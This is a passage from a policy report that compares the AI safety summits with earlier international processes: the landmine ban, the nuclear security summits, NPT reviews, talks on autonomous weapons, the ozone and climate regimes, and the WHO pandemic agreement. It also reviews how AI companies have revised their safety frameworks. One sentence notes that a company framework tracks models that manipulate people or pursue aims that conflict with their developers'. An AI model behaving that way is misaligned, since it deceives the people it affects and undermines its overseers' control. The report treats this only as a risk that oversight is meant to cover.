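The companies kept changing their frameworks after Paris, loosening some parts and tightening others. OpenAI relied on its existing framework at the summit and promised an update later in the year. That framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion or radiological and nuclear threats. But it requires safeguards during development, before any decision to release, if a model reaches the highest threshold.

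Google DeepMind issued the third version of its safety framework in September 2025. It covers models that manipulate people and models whose aims conflict with their developers' aims, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic has revised its framework most often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from February 2026 or later. Frequent revision can keep a framework in line with new models, but it also makes it harder to hold a company to its promises, since the text may have changed by the time anyone checks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0, though they also described the framework as comparatively detailed and noted its commitment to outside audits.

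Version 3.0 came out on 24 February 2026, eight days after the New Delhi summit opened. None of the three leading developers released a major revision in the last weeks before that summit. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had issued its second version in the same month as the Paris summit. Nobody had given the companies a task to finish by New Delhi, so the difference is weak evidence that companies respond to a date only when it comes with a task.

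Legal deadlines have since taken over some of the summit's role. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By then Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including how they set and assess thresholds, and to comply with it. A large developer that ignores its framework can therefore break Californian law, whereas the commitments made at Seoul were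 only promises.

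## Arms control and nuclear security: fast, slow and fixed-term processes

Diplomats working on arms control have tried nearly every schedule an AI summit host might consider. They have negotiated a ban in 14 months, held a series of summits and then chosen to end it, reviewed a treaty roughly every five years, and discussed one class of weapons for thirteen years. Much of this happened long enough ago that, unlike with the recent AI summits, there is a record of whether governments kept their promises.

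### The landmine ban

In the 1990s, governments negotiated about landmines twice, under different rules. The first talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. Those talks ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter restrictions on mines but no ban. The second negotiation produced a complete ban, which governments signed in Ottawa nineteen months after the CCW talks ended.

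The change began at a conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, for governments that favoured a ban. The delegates agreed only on a fairly weak declaration. In his closing speech, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported him at once, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. But *The Ottawa Process*, a study of the lessons for campaigners, reports that many delegates strongly criticised the deadline.

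| Date | Step | Days since the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1996 | Axworthy invites governments to sign by the end of 1997 | 0 |
| 10 December 1996 | UN General Assembly supports a ban by 155 votes to 0, with 10 abstentions | 66 |
| 12 February 1997 | Delegates from 111 countries begin discussing an Austrian draft in Vienna | 130 |
| June 1997 | 97 of the 154 countries at a conference in Brussels sign a declaration | About 260 |
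| 18 September 1997 | Negotiators in Oslo finish the treaty | 348 |
| 3 December 1997 | Governments begin signing in Ottawa | 424 |

The official history of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention records the UN vote, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World* gives the figures for Vienna and Brussels. The mine ban process, from invitation to signature, was 66 days shorter than the interval between the New Delhi and Geneva AI summits.

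Axworthy's date had no legal force, and no other government had agreed to it. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, he said at the signing that he had been unsure of the result but thought it "a risk worth taking". Such a date would probably have achieved little under the CCW's consensus rule, because an opponent could have blocked agreement until it passed, whereas opponents of the Ottawa process could only stay out.

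The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would take full part in the Oslo landmine negotiations, which lasted two and a half weeks, but it withdrew in the final days. The Acronym Institute reported that the dispute over American demands led to no substantive changes in the final draft. If the negotiators had needed consensus, they would have had to accept American terms or leave without a treaty.

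The early draft also mattered. Governments were already arguing over clauses four months after the invitation, and they finished the text seven months later. EU governments had only weeks for the Paris and New Delhi AI statements.

Governments also met many times in between, from Maputo and Tokyo to Sydney. Negotiators used some of these meetings to write the treaty, but many others served to persuade governments that only a total ban would work, according to Human Rights Watch (2011), which campaigned for the ban. The meetings were very frequent, but they all prepared for one signing. The G7, the AI summits and the UN Dialogue together meet nearly as often, but each produces its own text.

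The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999 and now has 162 parties. The ban went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, which have never joined, but their absence made it less secure. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they feared an attack from Russia, which had never given up its own mines. An agreement among willing governments to delay frontier AI models would probably face this kind of pressure much sooner, since a model released by a developer outside the agreement would immediately compete with those of developers inside it.

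The two negotiations don't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the decision rule, membership and leadership changed along with it. Norway used a similar approach for cluster munitions in 2007, after attempts under the CCW had failed. It invited 49 countries to Oslo, 46 agreed to work for a ban, and governments signed a treaty the following year. This makes it less likely that the landmine ban was a fluke, but Norway also combined a deadline with a group of willing governments, so its success doesn't separate the two effects either. Ministers also choose campaigns they think they can win. *The Ottawa Process* describes the Canadian decision as made with both glory and practicality in mind.

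### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the four nuclear security summits, which aimed to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014 and Washington again from 31 March 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings took place outside the UN and relied on voluntary promises. But they kept the same subject and almost the same participants, with 47 to 53 countries each time, which the AI summits have not done.

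US president Barack Obama called for the first nuclear security summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, was given the job of designing it that August, eight months before it opened, with a thin file to work from. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Holgate recalls that the sherpas spent many of their meetings on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. Their deputies met separately to draft the joint communiqué, identify possible national pledges and hear briefings on the threat. American embassies also asked individual governments for pledges and sometimes offered technical help.

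The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that the communiqués needed every country's consent and were full of caveats. The more demanding promises came from individual countries. Diplomats called these "house gifts", and they included promises such as shipping highly enriched uranium abroad or ratifying a treaty. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint promises that needed no one else's approval. There were 13 in Seoul and 14 in The Hague, each with between three and 35 signatories.

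In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) counted 60 national pledges made in 2010 and found that governments had fulfilled more than 90% of them by the Seoul summit. The official Nuclear Security Summit website puts the number at over 70, from 32 countries, and reports only that those countries had carried out most of their pledges by then. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives a larger running total. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018) give the highest count.

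| Summits | Who counted | Pledges | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Cann and colleagues | 60 | Over 90% by 2012 |
| 2010 | Official summit website | Over 70 | Most by 2012 |
| 2012 | Cann and colleagues | About 100 | – |
| 2010, 2012 and 2014 | The White House | Over 260 | Over 75% by March 2016 |
| 2016 | The White House | Nearly 90 | – |
| All four | Kutchesfahani and colleagues | Over 935 | – |

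The last figure, 935, is more than twice the White House total of about 350, apparently because it covers much more than promises. Kutchesfahani and colleagues worked mainly from national progress reports and listed many finished activities, such as a master's course in nuclear security in Algeria. Their total is therefore better read as a count of what governments said they had done or would do, and it can't be used to calculate a fulfilment rate.

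The high rates in the other counts probably also overstate the summits' effect, because governments chose their own pledges and a house gift could be something a country had recently completed. Governments rejected a common template for reporting progress before the Seoul summit, but more than 90% of participants submitted voluntary reports in 2012 and again in 2014. Cann and colleagues describe this as the end of a taboo, since many officials had believed that good nuclear security depended on secrecy.

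Some pledges were substantial. In 2010, Ukraine promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and it finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015.

Cann and colleagues argue that each approaching summit put pressure on governments to finish what they had promised. The dates on which countries gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium give this some support. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that did so between December 2010 and August 2017. Three of them finished in a month when leaders met (Ukraine and Mexico in March 2012, Argentina in April 2016). If the dates had been random, we would expect fewer than one. But the other 11 finished in months without a summit, perhaps because reactor conversions and uranium shipments are hard to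 schedule around one.

The nuclear security summits were about two years apart, longer than any interval in the AI series so far. Governments still kept most of their promises. Long intervals therefore don't have to lead to neglect if each government has a specific task and expects to report on it at the next meeting. The AI summits have neither national pledges of this kind nor progress reports.

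### What lapsed after 2016

The fourth Nuclear Security Summit was the last by agreement, and Holgate attributed the decision to "summit fatigue" among leaders. The fatigue set in after four summits in six years, whereas governments held the first four AI summits in 838 days (about 2.3 years).

The organisers planned for the work to continue after the summits. Leaders approved action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the sherpas were to keep meeting as a Nuclear Security Contact Group. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, and Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, assess what happened afterwards.

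| Follow-up | Later fate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | Dormant since the coronavirus pandemic |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies | Stopped when the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together |
| IAEA ministerial conferences | No agreed declaration in 2024, for the first time |
| 11 gift baskets that became IAEA documents open to all countries | Mostly dormant; only the one on insider threats had gained countries in the previous five years |
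| IAEA reviews of national security measures | Three in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic |
| Promises by the nuclear industry | Apparently forgotten |

In her contribution to the 2018 report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. American diplomats had tried to persuade governments to keep bringing new pledges to the IAEA's conferences, mostly without success.

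The end of the summits may not explain all of this. NTI (2020), a nonprofit that scores countries on nuclear security, found that improvements had slowed sharply over the previous two years and suggested that the loss of the summits was the reason. But its data show substantial improvements until 2018, two years after the last summit. Governments may have been finishing earlier projects during that time.

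Progress had also begun to slow while the summits were still running. Seven countries got rid of their weapons-usable material between 2012 and 2014, but only Uzbekistan did so in the next two years, according to Physics Today's *Safeguarding nuclear material may be losing urgency*. Countries with small stocks and willing governments had probably gone first, leaving the harder cases.

Later events make the cause even harder to identify. The pandemic took attention away from nuclear security, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided the IAEA's members. NTI (2026) reports that nuclear security has declined steeply in Russia. In the United States, it reports the largest drop it has recorded for any country, mainly because the American nuclear regulator has lost independence. A fifth or sixth summit might have kept the Contact Group active, but it would have done little to protect the regulator's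 independence.

The results that lasted best were those that no longer needed leaders' attention, such as the removal of uranium from a country. Treaty obligations have also held up fairly well. During the summit years, enough governments ratified an amendment to the main convention on protecting nuclear material for it to enter into force in May 2016. The amended treaty required a review conference after five years. Governments held it in 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed on a substantive text. They will meet again in 2027.

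### Five-yearly reviews of the nuclear treaty

Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have had much less success with their reviews. The treaty provides for a conference every five years to examine how members are carrying it out. The Arms Control Association's *Experts Assess NPT Review Conference* explains that these conferences can't amend the treaty. Their main product is therefore a document that reports progress and sets out further steps.

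Before the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments held two-week preparatory sessions in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025. Diplomats from 130 states then met in New York for almost four weeks. On 22 May, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he wouldn't put the eight-page draft forward because there was no consensus on it. Governments had spent about ten weeks in official meetings, more than at all the AI summits put together, without agreeing on a text.

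Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conferences last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the main reasons the three conferences since then failed to adopt one.

| Review | Time since the previous one | Main dispute |
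|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Five years | The United States opposed a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Seven years, because of the pandemic | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | Under four years | The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran, which Iran refused to accept |

The reviews failed after gaps of very different lengths, so the interval between them is unlikely to be the problem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time and that reviews shouldn't focus on such issues. Setting those issues aside would help only if the rest of the text were acceptable. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds that Russia alone blocked agreement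 in 2022 but that several countries were ready to do so in 2026. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, sees divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which are the treaty's three main areas. Removing the sentence on Iran might therefore have exposed another dispute.

*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026), an agency report, describes what negotiators removed from successive drafts before the talks failed. They dropped references to Iran's "non-compliance", concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to their last arms control treaty, which had expired in February. Under a strict consensus rule, negotiators can remove most of a text's substance and still fail to get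 it adopted, whereas governments at the AI summits that still object to a diluted text can decline to sign it.

Whether governments agree at a review seems to depend more on its scope than its timing. In 2022, they agreed at the review of the amended convention on nuclear material but failed to agree at the NPT review a few months later. Russia was at war in Ukraine during both. The convention deals with guarding material, whereas an NPT review also covers disarmament and regional conflicts. If each AI summit adds topics, the summits move towards a broad agenda like that of an NPT review.

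Failed reviews do less damage than failed summits might, because the treaty and the IAEA's inspections continue regardless. Reviews can also start useful work elsewhere. In the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, the Dutch diplomat Kees Nederlof traces the original convention on nuclear material to the 1975 NPT review. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and governments may find it harder to take the treaty seriously if they can't agree on what it requires.

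### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments have also spent thirteen years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the same convention in which they failed to agree a ban on landmines. The convention now has 128 parties, which still decide by consensus. Early on 21 November 2026, at the end of a five-day review conference in Geneva, the parties agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years. A group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

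The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so lack of preparation can't explain the cautious result. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that governments could use these elements to negotiate a treaty within a year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin formal treaty negotiations failed.

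Governments compromised on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Years of technical work had given them something to develop, but that work could not settle whether the major military powers would accept a treaty.

The talks now have a deadline, but it is much weaker than the one Axworthy set when he asked governments to sign a ban by a certain date. The experts can meet their deadline by delivering a voluntary text in 2028, and any government can still block a stronger text.

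Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did. The level of support is similar, with 155 countries voting for the landmine resolution in 1996 and 163 supporting an October 2026 resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. No government has yet offered to host a signing by a fixed date, perhaps partly because governments doubt the value of a treaty without the countries furthest ahead with the technology.

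A ban also needs a definition. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous because of how it functions, which its appearance may not reveal. Two drones could look identical even if a person controls every strike by one and software chooses the other's targets. An update could turn the first into the second, so an inspector who counted drones would learn little. The conference's Swiss president said the next two years should clarify which weapons governments can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Campaigners for the landmine ban had answered that question before they started, because they wanted to prohibit all anti-personnel mines.

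### What the AI summits can and can't copy

| Process | Cadence | Deadline | Preparation | Depth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Many meetings in 14 months | End of 1997 | Draft treaty ten months before signing | Complete ban, without three major powers |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Every two years, four times | The next summit | Meetings of sherpas and deputies; requests to individual governments | Cautious communiqués, but some demanding national pledges |
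| NPT reviews | About every five years | Last day of the conference | Three two-week sessions | No agreed document since 2010 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Expert meetings over thirteen years | 2028, set in 2026 | Agreed elements of an instrument | No rules yet; legal force undecided |

In this small group of processes, the decision rule predicts the depth of an agreement better than the schedule does. The landmine treaty and the house gifts didn't need everyone's consent, and both required some governments to do difficult things. Consensus produced caveats at the nuclear summits and deadlock at the NPT reviews, though the 2022 review of the convention on nuclear material shows that consensus can work for a narrow subject. An AI summit could use both methods, with governments signing a cautious declaration together and also making their own dated promises.

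The substance of those promises would be harder to copy, because officials can count mines and weigh uranium but have no comparable unit for the danger from frontier AI. The risk thresholds planned at Seoul might have supplied one. Governments could instead count models tested before release or serious incidents reported. Both counts would be useful, but they measure effort, and a country could test every model and still miss a dangerous capability.

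Governments cannot make most AI promises irreversible. A country that has given up its last bomb material has finished the job unless it acquires more, whereas an AI developer has to repeat its testing for each new model, perhaps within months. If the AI summits stopped, progress could therefore fade faster than it did in nuclear security, where much of the early work lasted.

Holgate's team brought leaders together because experts already knew how to improve nuclear security, and only the political will to pay for it was missing. A summit suited this task because a president can order a reactor converted. Researchers don't yet agree on how to show that a highly capable AI system is safe, and leaders can't resolve that with a pledge. In AI, leaders' summits would suit measures that officials already understand, such as funding a testing institute or requiring companies to report incidents.

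Another difficulty is which countries take part. The roughly 50 countries at the nuclear summits held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material, so their pledges could cover most of the problem. A mine ban can do good even without the major powers, because each country that joins stops laying mines on its own land. But safety rules for frontier AI would miss most of the leading developers if the United States and China stayed out. A group without those two countries would have to rely on controlling access to its markets, as Macron has proposed.

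## Climate, environment and health: yearly conferences and missed deadlines

The nuclear treaty's review conferences can't change the treaty they review. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on a chemical at an ordinary yearly meeting, and the new limits bind every member. The UN climate conferences are also yearly, but governments there can't impose deeper emission cuts on one another. Newer negotiations on pandemics and plastic pollution both missed the deadlines set at their start.

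Governments use such meetings to make rules, review whether everyone follows them, and tighten them later. A schedule that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others.

### How the ozone limits tightened

In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed on a framework convention to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. A framework convention sets up a way of working together and leaves the actual limits for later. That May, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 908 days after the convention.

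The protocol's first limits were fairly modest. For the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, richer countries had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

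The protocol also contains a procedure for changing its own numbers:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A government that wants a tighter schedule for a chemical already on the list submits its proposal at least six months before a meeting.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes most of the developing countries present and most of the others.
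4. The new schedule, called an adjustment, binds all members six months after they receive official notice. Nobody has to ratify it.

Members used this procedure for CFCs in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the yearly limits for richer countries as a percentage of their 1986 consumption.

| Year | 1987 protocol | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
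| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-year total | 405 | 145 | 25 |

Under the original text, a rich country could have used about four years' worth of its 1986 consumption between 1995 and 2000. After Copenhagen, it could use only three months' worth over the same period, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The change came just over five years after governments signed the protocol.

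The adjustment procedure also saved time. At the London meeting, members adopted the tighter CFC schedule as an adjustment, and it took effect in March 1991. They also adopted an amendment that added new chemicals to the list. Amendments need ratification and bind only the countries that ratify them, so this one didn't take effect until August 1992.

Conditions in the CFC industry also contributed to the rapid progress. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and substitutes became available sooner than many governments had expected. Without these conditions, members might seldom have used the procedure. But the procedure allowed governments to respond to more worrying scientific findings and better substitutes without starting a new negotiation.

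### Copenhagen and Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and its members have held a Conference of the Parties (COP) every year since 1995 except 2020. Most of these conferences deal with details, but two of them, in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015, had to produce a major new agreement by a deadline governments had set years before.

The 2007 conference in Bali set the Copenhagen deadline. A journalist who attended recalls, in [Re]Group's *Climate’s Winter Olympics*, a tired European delegate saying that his government would need a week to understand the action plan agreed there. Negotiators met often over the next two years, including five sessions in 2009 before the conference, but by that summer their draft was about 200 pages of competing wording. The main questions were still open when more than 100 leaders arrived for the last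 days in Copenhagen. Fewer than 30 governments wrote a short accord on the final night. Several others objected, and the conference only "took note" of it.

| | Copenhagen | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Governments set the deadline | December 2007 | December 2011 |
| Days from that decision to the opening | 723 | 1,450 |
| National emission targets | Mostly open or disputed at the conference | Submitted by most countries beforehand |
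| Leaders attended | At the end | On the first day |
| Result | An accord that the conference didn't adopt | A treaty |

Governments had twice as long to prepare for Paris, but they also settled national pledges earlier in the process. In 2013 they asked every country to prepare its own emissions pledge well before the conference. The United States and China announced theirs together in November 2014, and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the end of the conference. Negotiators therefore didn't have to decide how much each country should cut, the question most likely to make the talks fail. Leaders came on the first day, gave their negotiators political backing and went home, so ministers had almost two weeks to finish the text.

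Letting countries set their own targets also made the Paris Agreement less demanding. Countries must submit pledges, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to reach their targets. Copenhagen might have gone better if governments had asked for as little. Its failure probably helped Paris too, because it persuaded many governments that they couldn't negotiate each other's targets. The politics had also improved by 2015, when the United States and China were both pushing for a deal. The comparison supports settling the hardest question before leaders arrive, or agreeing to leave it to each country. It provides much less evidence about whether two years is too short for negotiations.

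### Five-year pledges at yearly conferences

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a new pledge every five years, which is supposed to go further than its last one. Two years before the pledges are due, governments complete a global stocktake, a review of their collective progress. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 and informed the pledges due in 2025. The second will end in November 2028, according to Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*, and the next pledges are due in 2030.

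Unlike an ozone adjustment, a new climate pledge binds no other country, and no vote can make a reluctant country go further. Most governments missed the original February 2025 deadline, and many submitted their pledges only as that year's conference in Brazil approached. Simon Stiell, head of the UNFCCC secretariat, said then that the latest pledges would cut global emissions by 12% from 2019 levels by 2035, according to The Japan Times' *Clamor for change builds inside the world's COP30 climate negotiations* (2025). He also credits the Paris Agreement with helping to lower projected warming by 2100 from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. Some of that drop would have happened anyway because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper.

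At the conferences between these five-yearly dates, governments have struggled even to repeat what they agreed earlier. In Dubai, they called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They have not managed to reaffirm that call at any conference since, as a veteran of 17 climate conferences points out in The Brussels Times' *COP31 collapse* (2026).

The political declaration at the latest conference, COP31, held in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, failed partly because it didn't mention fossil fuels. Negotiators worked almost 50 hours past the scheduled close, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The last draft of the "Antalya Pact" acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C, but the EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, preferring no declaration to a weak one. At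 the AI summits, governments that wanted stronger wording on risk have usually signed the weaker text anyway.

The conference hadn't needed a pact. Stiell had told reporters in July that COP31 would have no large item to negotiate, unlike the previous two conferences, according to Down To Earth's *It is time for reform in COP negotiation methods* (2026). Ryan Hobert of the UN Foundation told [Re]Group that the Turkish and Australian presidencies had made an "unforced error" by adding an ambitious political text to an otherwise low-stakes meeting. Governments made more progress on less visible work. They extended by three years a programme on helping workers through the energy transition, created a platform to help the poorest countries carry out their adaptation plans, and settled arrangements for a fund and for sharing technology.

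Governments had less success in reviewing a promise from the year before. In Brazil, they had agreed to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. In Antalya, they couldn't agree on the baseline, so nobody can yet calculate the target. Meeting again after twelve months didn't help, because the original promise hadn't set a baseline for measuring progress.

### Should the climate conferences be less frequent?

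Officials have discussed since 2012 whether to hold climate conferences every year. In 2014, the UNFCCC's then head, Christiana Figueres, suggested that yearly conferences might be unnecessary once governments had finished the Paris deal, because the calendar had become too crowded and the work would shift to carrying out decisions (King, 2014, *Global negotiations could take place every two years*). Governments responded that December by asking for more analysis. Ten years later, the secretariat was still describing the options, which included a conference every two years, alternating large and small sessions, and alternating between a host country and the secretariat's home in Bonn (UNFCCC, 2024).

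None of this has changed the yearly schedule, probably mainly because changing it requires consensus. The convention requires a conference every year unless the members decide otherwise. A single determined government can therefore keep the conferences yearly, so the schedule doesn't show that most governments think a year is the right interval.

Those who want fewer conferences point first to their cost and high attendance. Ovais Sarmad, a former deputy head of the secretariat, puts the cost of a recent COP at $150 million to $250 million. *Reimagining a Fit for Purpose Climate Regime* (Sharma, 2026) reports his estimate along with research by Benito Müller of Oxford Climate Policy, who found that attendance jumped at each conference meant to produce a treaty and never returned to its old level.

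| Conferences | Participants |
|---|---|
| Before Kyoto (average) | 2,700 |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 9,600 |
| 1998–2006 (average) | 4,800 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | 25,000 |
| 2010–2014 (average) | 10,600 |
| Paris, 2015 | 28,000 |
| 2016–2019 (average) | 20,000 |

The Antalya climate summit was the largest so far. *Climate summits still have great value but they must evolve* (Hammond, 2026) puts its attendance at almost four times that of Paris. Poor and vulnerable countries can rarely afford to host a summit this large. Small delegations can't follow all the parallel talks, and negotiators have fewer of the chance conversations that help them compromise.

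Others fear that a longer gap between conferences would weaken the pressure on governments. Avinash Persaud, an adviser at the Inter-American Development Bank, told The Japan Times that conferences every two years would lose momentum. For small island states, the yearly conference is a rare chance to get the world's attention and ask for money, according to The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026). Fiji's chief negotiator considers the process vital for holding governments to their existing promises. Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, a former Peruvian environment minister, worried that if governments reopen the rules now, those that deny climate change could take control of the reform.

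During the 2024 conference, Figueres, former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and others published an open letter asking for smaller, more frequent meetings devoted to solutions (Turan, *Global climate leaders call for urgent overhaul of UN climate process*). Ten years earlier, Figueres had proposed fewer conferences. The two positions are compatible if large political events become rarer and working meetings more common.

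Holding conferences every two years would also fit badly with the Paris Agreement. Stocktakes end in 2028, 2033 and 2038, so a conference held only in even years would miss every other one. Governments could hold extra sessions in those years, but the calendar would soon look much like the present one. A failed conference would also cause a longer delay. After Antalya, governments can try again in Ethiopia in November 2027, but on a two-year schedule they would have had to wait until 2028.

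However, a yearly conference puts pressure on governments to produce a result every year. The Antalya presidencies had no mandate for a major text but tried to produce one, and its collapse overshadowed the decisions governments did make. Müller's proposal to split each COP into three separate events would address this better than holding COPs less often. Negotiators would meet in Bonn, in a centre that holds about 5,000 people. Leaders would meet elsewhere, and only when they had something to decide, for example about nine months before the conference in a year when new pledges are due. The trade fair would move around the region that holds the presidency. Switzerland is instead attaching the Geneva AI summit to a trade fair, which saves money but may bring some of the same distractions.

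Two former negotiators, Ruchti-Crowley and Watkinson (2026), propose in *Reforming the UNFCCC Sessions to Improve Negotiations and Support Implementation* that the sessions follow a programme covering several years, so that governments don't take up every item every year. Governments would negotiate formally only on matters that need a decision, and officials who run energy or transport policy would use the remaining time to compare what had worked. Delegations would also need a "head of implementation", because the people who usually attend are experts in drafting and often know little about, say, running an electricity grid.

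The formal proposals are more cautious than any of these. UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), a set of draft conclusions from June, recommends dates for yearly conferences up to 2033 and invites governments to send in ideas on efficiency by 31 March 2027, for discussion that June. The measures listed so far include grouping events together, minimising clashes and sending out documents two weeks ahead, but not meeting less often.

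On 3 December 2026, after the failure in Antalya, Stiell announced changes to the secretariat's work. The secretariat will help successive presidencies plan together, advise them more closely, stay in contact with governments all year, and do more to track promises and help countries keep them. He kept the conferences yearly, and the reforms do not end the consensus rule, as The Asian Age's *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31 Talks Collapse* reported. Panama had called for a route to majority voting. Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who co-chaired the conference, pointed out that governments would need consensus to end the consensus rule.

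Stiell's plan for continuity seems the part most relevant to the AI summits, because their hosts also replace one another's agendas. The climate series at least has a secretariat that can carry out such a plan between conferences.

### The pandemic agreement

In December 2021, during the coronavirus pandemic, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on an agreement to handle the next pandemic better, and gave themselves until May 2024 to finish. They hadn't finished when the World Health Assembly, the WHO's yearly meeting of governments, opened that month, so they extended the talks by up to a year. The Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

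Governments finished the pandemic agreement on the second attempt partly by postponing the hardest question, which was how to run an exchange of pathogen samples and data for medical products. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The details went into a separate annex, which governments were to finish by May 2026.

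They missed that deadline as well. In spring 2026 they agreed to continue until May 2027, or to finish sooner at a special session, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Negotiators then met for two weeks in July, one in September and two in November, with informal meetings in between. On 13 November they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

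The remaining dispute is about who can obtain genetic data and on what terms. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to see the sequences anonymously. Developing countries fear that they would then be unable to identify a company that used their outbreak data, let alone claim vaccines from that company. A company that hasn't signed a contract has no clear duty to supply them.

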